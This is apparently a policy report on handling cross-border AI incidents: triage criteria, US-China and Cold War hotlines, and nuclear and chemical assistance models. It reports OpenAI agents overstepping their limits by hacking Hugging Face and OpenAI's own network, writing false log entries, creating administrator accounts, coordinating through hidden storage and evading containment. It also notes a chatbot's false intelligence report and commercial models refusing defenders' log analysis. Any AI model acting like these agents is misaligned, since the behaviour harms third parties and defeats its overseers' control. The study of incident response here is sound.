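Gomez and colleagues published their criteria in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so the assessment below is not theirs. Other assessors could disagree with it.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes, even before anyone knew whose agents they were | Yes |
| Scope | Included | Included |
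| Immediate danger | Probably yes, so escalate | Probably no |
| Pattern | Linked to the Medicare breach, but only in hindsight | Linked to the Hugging Face attack |
| Severity | Below level 4 on public evidence | Level 2 or so |
| Spread | Unclear | No if judged alone, yes as part of a cluster |
| Irreversible harm | None known that affects other countries | None known |
| Near miss | Alert, if the case gets this far | Alert |

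In the Hugging Face case, the result depends on the immediate-danger criterion. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, nobody had publicly identified the developer, so no one could confirm that a developer was able to shut the agents down. Read literally, the criterion requires escalation. OpenAI might answer that it controlled the computers and could have stopped the runs at any time, but this is harder to take for granted because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Even if an assessor accepted OpenAI's answer, the case would probably still lead to an alert, because developers worldwide download software from Hugging Face and tampering with it could have done severe damage.

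The Medicare breach exposes a gap in the spread criterion, under which the assessor counts only countries where harm occurred. The agent belonged to an American company and the damage was in Australia, so the incident clearly crossed a border, but the assessor would count only one country. The case would end in an alert, assuming that access to patients' records, which the agent did not reach, would have been severe. An alert would have been useful because staff at Services Australia would have found it harder to treat an official notice of an AI incident as a routine vulnerability report. Case studies by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggest that how people frame an event influences whether they see it as an isolated failure or a wider threat.

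Joining the two cases changes the outcome, because together they caused harm in two countries and the assessor would have to escalate them. They happened about three weeks apart, within the 30-day window for a shared technical cause, and both agents came out of OpenAI's internal runs. But the spread criterion has no minimum severity, so a chatbot scam that cost one person in France and one in Canada $50 each would also qualify, even though it doesn't need an international response. The EU's network for cyber crises has a better test. It acts when an incident has a significant impact on at least two member states or is more than one can handle alone. An AI body could copy this test and add cases in which the developer and the victim are in different countries.

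Neither incident clearly meets the thresholds in the two AI laws. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the Medicare agent did not access any patients' records. SB 53's clause on deception might cover the agents' false log entries in the Hugging Face case, but lawyers could argue at length over whether the entries increased a catastrophic risk.

The timing of reports matters more than any of these details, because no government could have applied the criteria to the Medicare breach before OpenAI reported it. Gomez and colleagues note that developers usually see the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them, so how well a triage procedure works depends on the rules requiring developers to report.

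### False alarms and missed incidents

A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one misses serious incidents. Let q be the chance that an incident is serious, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a serious incident. Escalation is worthwhile when

qM > (1 − q)F

or in other words when q is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 2 per cent. Of the cases right at that threshold, 49 in 50 would turn out to be harmless, and it would still have been correct to escalate all of them.

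This is a strong argument for caution, but it treats F as fixed, when F rises with repeated false alarms. Duty officers stop answering calls, and developers stop reporting incidents if every report draws in a dozen governments. Officials can avoid this by sending an alert instead of escalating. Suppose that a needless alert does a tenth as much harm as a needless escalation, and that an alert prevents half the loss from a serious incident while an escalation prevents all of it. With the same M, officials should discard cases below about 0.4 per cent, send an alert between 0.4 and 3.5 per cent, and escalate above that. The inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate q that precisely, but the result suggests that alerts should be common and escalations fairly rare.

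The same reasoning applies to reporting duties. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. They saw that a narrow definition of an incident misses early warnings, while a broad one brings in too many reports of little value. The remedy that gained support was a broad definition, with mandatory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. That would reduce the number of unhelpful reports, but it would let developers choose whether to report the cases they would most like to keep quiet. It would be safer to require at least a short notice of any near miss that could have reached level 4.

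Officials who have never handled an ambiguous incident will tend either to panic or to wait, and practice would reduce both errors. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Governments need the same rehearsals.

### When states disagree

When a company is at fault for an AI incident abroad, its home state may insist that the incident is minor while the affected state calls it a crisis. If either could decide alone whether an international response is needed, the home state would suppress too many incidents or the affected state would escalate too many. Requiring consensus would let the home state block a response by withholding its agreement.

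WHO's procedure for declaring emergencies is a reasonable model. The Director-General consults the state where the outbreak began and, if the two cannot agree within 48 hours, takes the Emergency Committee's advice and decides. Neither the state nor the committee has a veto. In July 2022 the committee's members leaned nine to six against declaring mpox an emergency, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

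This arrangement's weakness is its heavy reliance on one official, who needs the cooperation of the governments concerned and may hesitate to offend them. An AI body could reduce this pressure by giving its head less discretion. Any affected state could obtain an alert by asking for one and supplying basic facts. Cases on the immediate-danger list would escalate automatically, much as a case of smallpox is always reported to WHO. The head of the body, with a small expert panel, would decide only the cases in between and would have to do so within a day or two.

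Powerful states would accept this only if escalation carried no penalty. WHO's recommendations are not binding, which is partly why governments tolerate the Director-General's freedom to make them. Escalating an AI incident should bring technical help and requests for information, and leave blame for later. The escalation should also be provisional. If the home state disputes how serious an incident is, the higher rating could lapse after a week unless the head of the body renewed it on new evidence. The home state could have its reasons circulated with the notice, but it could not block the notice.

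## Direct channels between governments

A day or two is fast for an expert panel, but some incidents leave less time. If an American AI agent began shutting down pumps at a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing might have to decide within the hour whether the United States was attacking them. A hotline, which is a direct line between two governments, lets one tell the other within minutes that an event is an accident, before the other responds to it as an attack.

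A hotline message needs fewer facts than a report, which has to contain enough for somebody to act on, such as which systems an agent entered. The message can help with hardly any facts because it mainly conveys that nobody ordered the event and that someone is trying to stop it. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) gives the example of an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US military wants China's armed forces to know that the system's actions are unintended. In another example, China learns that an AI system in a third country is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington may then have only minutes to work together, though neither built the system.

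### The Washington–Moscow link and its successors

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Using written messages reduced the risk of a misheard word and gave both leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would probably notice a fault before the link was needed in a crisis.

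American and Soviet leaders first used their direct link in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have taken the aircraft for an American strike on Egypt. President Johnson told Moscow what had happened and that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Moscow passed this on to Egypt. The message was short and arrived early, and Soviet forces could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

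The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do more routine work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them the next year, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices of missile launches and other information that arms control treaties require. Under the New START treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty, when relations were at their worst in decades, and stopped most of these notices. It said it would still announce missile launches under an older agreement.

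In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to computer security. Either side could use the centres to ask about a cyber incident that seemed to come from the other's territory. The agreement also provided for a telephone line between senior security officials and exchanges between the two countries' computer emergency teams. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russia denied interfering. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in 2019 that Moscow had answered the American messages and offered to publish the whole exchange, but that Washington had refused. The two sides were able to communicate, but this did not settle the dispute because Washington was complaining about something it believed Russia was doing on purpose.

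Most countries have no hotline to a great power. In May 2024, the United Nations opened a directory of cyber contacts, in which each state can list a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious incidents. More than 90 states had joined by the launch. UN staff send occasional test messages to see who responds. The directory is voluntary, and nobody has to answer a call. However, a group of government experts at the UN recommended in 2021 that a state at least acknowledge a notice of a cyber incident, adding that this does not mean agreeing with it. An AI channel could adopt this rule unchanged, since it requires very little of the receiving state.

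### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the wrong building. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Calls on the hotline went unanswered both times, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.

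The Belgrade bombing is the more worrying of the two cases for AI. Hotlines exist for accidents that look like attacks, which is how the United States described the bombing. Yet China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.

The US and Chinese defence ministries have had their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Karson and Koh note that a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. China left the line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States and an American fighter shot it down. China had never formally suspended the line, but it had cancelled several related military talks after Pelosi's visit.

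Better equipment would not have helped in any of these cases. Beijing stayed silent partly to show anger, and Chinese officials may also have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. An AI channel with the same weakness would also fail, so it matters who answers and what that person may say without asking permission.

### The US-China AI channel

The current plan goes back at least to May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

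On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent called this a "notification mechanism" and said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he presented the idea as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, which Beijing has long wanted to reopen. China's state news agency mentioned "AI-related issues" but did not address the proposal.

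Five days later the two leaders had agreed to the channel. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing followed on Saturday. In the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House sentence, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, is almost identical but uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both texts also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese text.

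The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the text does not connect them.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the hotline as still a concept, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu. China's foreign ministry referred a question about the hotline to other departments. Foreign Minister Wang Yi was more positive about the wider dialogue. He said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) in The New Indian Express.

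Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, when he told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the two countries were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither topic.

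Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included this. The two governments do not appear to have published any terms for the incident channel by early December.

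### What the two governments have left open

| Question | What officials have said publicly | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones that could affect national security | Each side applies its own threshold |
| Whose systems? | The notifying country's own models, by Bessent's account | A victim that cannot identify the system has no clear way to ask |
| Who staffs it? | Nothing | A warning reaches someone who cannot assess it or act on it |
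| Must the other side reply? | Nothing | Silence, as in 1999 and 2001 |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | The two sides take incompatible steps |
| Does it cover military AI? | Nothing, though a military memorandum is planned | Each channel's staff leave the incident to the other |

The threshold is politically the hardest of these to settle. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. Wang Zhiyuan describes a Chinese worry that one side will write the definition alone and then use it to make demands on the other. A simple answer is to let each government decide what to send, and let either ask about any incident it considers serious. Neither would then need to accept the other's definition before using the channel.

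The right to ask about an incident, which WHO already has for disease outbreaks, matters because a government may not know that one of its own companies is involved. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face in July. Beijing might well have suspected an American intelligence agency, and by Bessent's description, Washington would have sent a warning only if it knew whose agents they were. A question from Beijing on the first day could have prompted Washington to find out.

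A duty to reply need not be burdensome either. It could require the person on duty to acknowledge a message within, say, 30 minutes and give a time for the next contact, so that the sender would at least know somebody had read the message. A government that wanted to express anger could do so in the reply.

### The institute's proposal

Karson and Koh wrote their recommendations between the May summit and the September agreement. They would have the channel handle discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property and which require an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include an autonomous system malfunctioning and criminals stealing a model's weights. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

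They argue that a new line is needed because the existing ones are slow, lack AI specialists, have no agreed definitions or procedures for AI, and tend to go unused when relations are bad. Each of their main recommendations addresses at least one of these faults.

The channel would be voluntary and used only for communication, with no enforceable commitments. This makes it easier for both governments to accept, and Karson and Koh see it as one of the least demanding ways to manage the risk. However, a government could stay silent when silence is most dangerous. A voluntary line still seems worth having, because a state whose system has malfunctioned usually wants the other side to know that it was an accident. A state has more reason to hide an embarrassing failure that the other side has not noticed.

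Staff would also use the channel regularly outside emergencies. The hourly tests on the Moscow link and the daily traffic of the risk reduction centres support this recommendation. People who exchange routine messages every week learn each other's forms and vocabulary, and they notice unusual messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

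The evidence for putting the channel in civilian agencies is more mixed. Karson and Koh argue that military institutions are more likely to cut contact during a political dispute, and the record of the Defense Telephone Link supports this. But the calls that failed in 1999 and 2001 were on a line between political leaders. Civilian staff may be somewhat more likely to answer, but only if their superiors allow it.

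The proposal suggests that the State Department, which already runs the US risk reduction centre, manage the American side of the channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States so far, but it has no comparable crisis centre, so another department should probably run the channel day to day, even if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent continues to negotiate.

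The channel would exclude attribution, and governments would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other means. This is meant to keep discussions of facts from becoming arguments about blame. But officials rarely know in the first hour whether an incident is hostile, so the channel's staff would have to accept incidents of unknown cause and refer elsewhere any that turned out to be deliberate.

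Karson and Koh concede that neither country has good reporting of AI incidents at home, so an official who says "it isn't ours" may simply be uninformed. They would still start building a channel, because that takes time, and would improve domestic reporting in parallel. This is probably right, provided staff can answer "we don't know yet" without embarrassment.

The argument for a channel between only two countries is that a small group can coordinate faster and has fewer competing agendas, and others can still join later. A two-country channel does not help a country like Australia, which would need a body with more members.

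### Lies, secrets and concessions

A state could attack deliberately and then use the channel to call the attack an accident. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet official in Washington, privately gave the Kennedy administration a false assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. The American government still wanted a hotline afterwards, presumably because it thought it could judge the messages for itself.

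How much a message should reassure its recipient depends on how often an attacker would send the same one. Let a be the chance of an accident before any message arrives, and s the chance that an attacker would falsely claim an accident. If a state with a real accident always sends a message, the chance of an accident once a message has arrived is

a / (a + (1 − a)s)

If a = 0.5 and every attacker would also send the message (s = 1), the chance stays at 0.5 and the message is useless. If only one attacker in five would send it (s = 0.2), the chance rises to about 0.83. The numbers are invented to illustrate why the sender should aim for a message that an attacker would rather not send.

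An attacker can easily claim that an intrusion was an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. It is more credible if the sender lists the internet addresses that the agent is using, because the recipient can then block them. The sender can also promise to shut the system down at a stated time, which lets the recipient check whether the activity stops. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the recipient has noticed anything, since an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it. None of these steps proves good faith, because an attacker could sacrifice one operation to protect another. The recipient should therefore keep defending its networks during the exchange.

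Convincing details may also be secret, so one worry is that a government will use the channel to fish for information. A notice could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a question could show how much the sender has detected. The risk is smaller if the two sides mainly exchange facts about the victim's systems, such as addresses, times and affected files. The victim can check these against its own records, and they reveal little about how the model works. A fixed form and a right to decline questions that go beyond it would also help. A government would still learn something from a refusal, but probably no more than from silence.

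The American concern that Karson and Koh discuss most fully is that China could seek concessions in return for taking part, as it has in earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side can gain much by withholding a channel that both believe they need. They see signs that both governments are becoming similarly worried. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington, and Chinese experts also took the model seriously. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

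This is a fair argument for why China would join, which it has since agreed to do, but it is less convincing about whether China would stay in during a dispute. Both countries presumably valued communication in 2022 too, yet China cut off military talks. The AI talks have also grown out of trade negotiations, and in September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could easily be used as leverage in those negotiations. Greer's decision to keep chip controls out of the talks reduces that risk. The governments could reduce it further by agreeing in the terms not to suspend the channel over an unrelated dispute. China might break such a promise, but it would have to do so openly.

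### The Chinese ship

Two days before Bessent made his proposal, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst for US special operations forces in the Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report that looked like any other. The report circulated within the military, and commanders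 began preparing to intercept the ship.

Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report only "just before the planned operation", according to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The same sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

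If the sources are right, this was a near miss, and the danger came from people who believed a chatbot. Unlike in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, no AI system did anything to the other country.

A direct channel to Beijing would probably not have caught the error. American officers could have asked what the ship was carrying, but they thought it was moving nuclear parts, so asking would have risked warning the crew. They would also have had little reason to trust the answer. Checks inside the US military stopped the operation, and better checks would have stopped it sooner.

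The line would have mattered if the boarding had gone ahead. Armed Americans would have been on a Chinese ship in a war zone, perhaps after a fight with its crew, and Beijing would have had to guess whether the boarding was the start of something larger. Once officials found the mistake, they could have used the line to explain it within minutes and say that the boarding party was leaving. China could have watched the party leave, as the Soviet Union could watch the aircraft in 1967.

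Washington could also have told Beijing about the near miss afterwards, but apparently did not. When reporters asked about CNN's story, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know of the matter, according to Wang Zhiyuan. Telling Beijing would have been embarrassing, and American officials may have hoped that the story would never come out. But China then learned of the near miss, at least officially, from press reports that it had "almost started a war", without an American explanation.

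Wang Zhiyuan suggests that the episode led to the channel, since CNN's report, the proposal and the agreement came within nine days of each other, but notes that neither government has connected the two. CNN's report cannot have been the channel's origin, because the two governments had been discussing AI risks since May, though American officials may have had the ship in mind all along.

It is unclear whether the new channel would cover such a case. An intelligence report based on a chatbot's mistake might count as a serious incident involving an American model, or both sides might handle it under the planned military memorandum. A civilian official who received the first call would need to reach the naval command at once, since only the navy could recall a boarding party. The two governments could address this by giving the staff of each channel a direct line to the other and rehearsing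 the handover together.

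## Containment and technical help

The navy could have recalled a boarding party from the Chinese ship, but an AI incident usually has no single commander, and the official who answers a hotline may control none of the systems involved.

### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can do | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the model, revoke its agents' credentials, lock away the weights | Copies on other people's machines |
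| Cloud provider | Suspend machines and accounts | The attacker opens new ones elsewhere |
| Victim | Isolate systems, repair the flaw, replace stolen passwords | Other victims remain exposed |
| State | Order any of these steps on its own territory | Companies and machines abroad |

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let a malicious dataset run code on its servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the agents kept running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they turned back to OpenAI's own research network and had administrator access to part of it by 19 July.

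OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. On 27 June, its monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server that supplied their software packages, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet by another route. The responders had fixed one flaw without understanding that the agents were working together to find more.

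The second attempt at containment was far more thorough but still took time. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had locked the weights of the whole model family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Meanwhile, agents from a different experimental model had found a secret key that the earlier agents left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. Responders therefore have to clean up what agents leave behind as well as stop them.

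The agents also kept stolen credentials and attack code in a customer's account at a storage company, and launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Either provider could have suspended the account without knowing whose agents were using it, if someone had told it what to look for.

States can compel companies to act. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the US order on Anthropic in June had a similar effect through export law. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But the bill's incident-reporting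 duty excludes structured testing, so the Secretary might not hear of a case like the Hugging Face hack in time to issue an order.

### A model that nobody can switch off

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. If an open-weight or stolen model is running on unknown hardware, its developer cannot stop it. The developer can still explain how the model tends to behave, which is especially useful for a stolen model that few outsiders have studied. Responders otherwise have to contain the attack without control of the model, by shutting down the machines it attacks from, fixing the flaws it exploits and replacing stolen passwords.

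The machines that carry out an attack may be far from the hardware that runs the model. Hugging Face saw thousands of actions coming from many short-lived rented environments, with a control system that moved itself between public services. Closing one of these environments achieves little. If an attacker opens r machines an hour and providers take T hours to close each one, about r × T are running at any time. In a hypothetical case with 10 new machines an hour and a delay of 24 hours, about 240 would be running. Cutting the delay to one hour would leave about 10. An attacker could open machines faster, but that takes more money or more stolen accounts.

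Fast suspensions will sometimes affect innocent customers. The owner of the application on Modal was a victim too, and shutting the application down would have interrupted their work. During an attack, a short suspension with a quick way to appeal seems reasonable.

OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon. It competes with the makers of those models, but the estimated lag of open models behind closed ones also supports this forecast. A response plan that relies only on calling the developer will not be enough for long.

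### Help after a nuclear accident

A state that can't contain an incident alone needs outside experts. In September 1986, states adopted a convention on nuclear assistance alongside the one on notification. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), help arrives in these steps:

1. The affected state describes what it needs to another state or to the IAEA. The accident may have started anywhere.
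2. The IAEA offers its own resources and passes the request to states that may have the right people or equipment.
3. Each state that receives the request promptly answers whether it can help, and on what terms.
4. The team goes to work under the overall direction of the requesting state, with a supervisor from its own side.

The convention also settles legal questions that could take weeks to resolve. Helpers have immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work. The requesting state handles claims for damage they cause, except for wilful misconduct. States can opt out of these terms when they join. Each side must protect the other's confidential information and use it only for the response. Help may be free, and the helping state should consider the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to charge.

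The IAEA's Response and Assistance Network is a register of the experts and equipment that each country could send. A state can call for help at any hour, but according to *RANET*, an IAEA leaflet on the network, registration does not oblige a country to send anything. Gulf Today (2024) counted 43 registered countries. An earlier IAEA list of 35 included China, Russia and the United States, so rivals can belong to the same scheme. Members also practise requesting and offering help in a yearly exercise, which 39 states joined in 2019, according to Harvey, of the IAEA's nuclear safety department.

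Much of the nuclear assistance system would suit AI incidents. Experts could start work remotely within minutes, so permission would matter more than transport. A team that connects to a power company's network could also learn how to attack it later, which is a good reason to let the requesting state choose its helpers. The nuclear liability rules already cover companies acting for a helping state, which would be useful because most AI specialists work for companies.

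### Help against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets stricter deadlines. Under the OPCW's *Article X*, a member can ask for detectors, protective equipment, antidotes and advice if it believes someone has used chemical weapons against it or that another state's banned activities threaten it. The Director-General forwards the request immediately, and within 12 hours at most, to members that have volunteered emergency help. An investigation begins within 24 hours and should take no more than 72 hours. The Executive Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to vote, by simple majority, on further help. Without extensions, a decision takes five or six days at most. The Director-General can send emergency help before the vote if there is enough proof of victims and the need is urgent.

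Members must also contribute money to a fund in advance, agree to supply help on demand, or declare what help they could send. An AI body could set the same requirement, with cloud credits or specialists' time in place of antidotes.

Ukraine has sought help by simpler routes. In March 2022 it asked other members directly for protective help and told them to contact its embassy in The Hague, according to Arms Control Today's *Ukraine Seeks Protection Against Possible Chemical Attack*. In 2024 it asked for technical assistance under a general clause of the convention instead of Article X (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW sent several teams that year and trained 60 Ukrainian experts and 60 first responders, according to its account of its work there. The general clause requires no vote on whether a threat or attack justifies help. An AI body should have a similar route, because a victim may need someone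 to read its logs long before anyone can say whether the incident was an attack.

### Computer emergency teams

National computer emergency teams already help each other contain network attacks. When one team traces an attack to a machine abroad, it asks the team in that country to contact the machine's owner or provider. Many teams can't order a company to do anything, so they rely on contacts and trust. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, connects hundreds of teams, and regional groups hold joint drills. Under a voluntary UN norm of 2015, states should not attack each other's teams or use their own for attacks.

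This network is the obvious place to start, but political disputes can cut off technical contacts too. In 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export controls. Public warnings can also be slow. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, summarised the Hugging Face disclosure in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) five days after the disclosure appeared. Thai companies that used the platform would have wanted to replace their access tokens sooner.

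### National plans

China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 replaced one from 2005. According to Xinhua's text of the plan, it classes network and data security incidents as accidents, in the same group as nuclear ones, and makes local authorities mainly responsible for managing emergencies. The plan also lists AI security among areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", as Zhang and colleagues report, but this listing does not set out a procedure. A more detailed, non-binding guide followed in September. According to Digital Policy Alert, it calls for AI providers to set up response teams, write plans for each type and level of incident, and hold training and drills.

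The EU and the American states leave more of the planning to developers. The EU's code of practice asks them to define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. It also asks them to estimate when their models will pass the highest level, so that authorities can prepare. California and New York require large developers to publish similar frameworks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed adding AI to CISA's existing instructions for cyber incidents.

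China's approach makes it clearer which officials take charge, while the Western rules are more specific about which model capabilities are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues want China to add similar detail by requiring developers to commit in advance to precautions for each level of dangerous capability. Cooperation between countries is the bigger gap. In the World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries, about 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery, but fewer than 30 per cent had them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises.

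### When the defender's AI refuses

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

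Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. By Hugging Face's estimate, they did in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch drew more attention than the attack. The model's Chinese origin was probably less important than Hugging Face's ability to run it without anyone's permission, which an attacker can also do.

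Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware. That is good advice for a company with spare computing power and expert staff, but a small hospital is unlikely to have either. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence.

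Developers need to vet response teams before an attack, because approval afterwards comes too late. An international body could keep a list of teams that developers agree to accept. A government might try to put its own hackers on the list, so approved teams should be able to use the developers' models for tasks such as reading logs, but still be blocked from using them to write new attacks. National teams would still need a model of their own, because an export order like the one in June could cut them off from a commercial one.

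### Who receives the details

Information that helps defenders can also help attackers. On 19 July OpenAI's agents found published attack code for a known flaw in the Linux operating system, adapted it and took control of the machine they were running on. OpenAI was careful about disclosing the flaws its agents had discovered. It told JFrog, the maker of the package server, about one of them on 6 July and later helped test repairs. When it announced the incident publicly on 21 July, it did not name JFrog or the flaw.

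Security teams already label sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red means only the named recipients, amber means people in the recipient's organisation or its clients who need to know, green means the wider security community, and clear means anyone. An AI body could adopt the labels and add rules on timing, perhaps like these:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
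|---|---|---|
| Attackers' addresses and signs of intrusion | All national contact points | At once |
| Steps that block the attack | Contact points, then the public | At once, if they don't reveal the flaw |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Their owners | At once |
| Details of an unrepaired flaw | The software's maker | At once; others after repair or a fixed deadline |
| Full logs and the model's methods | Vetted investigators | When they need them |

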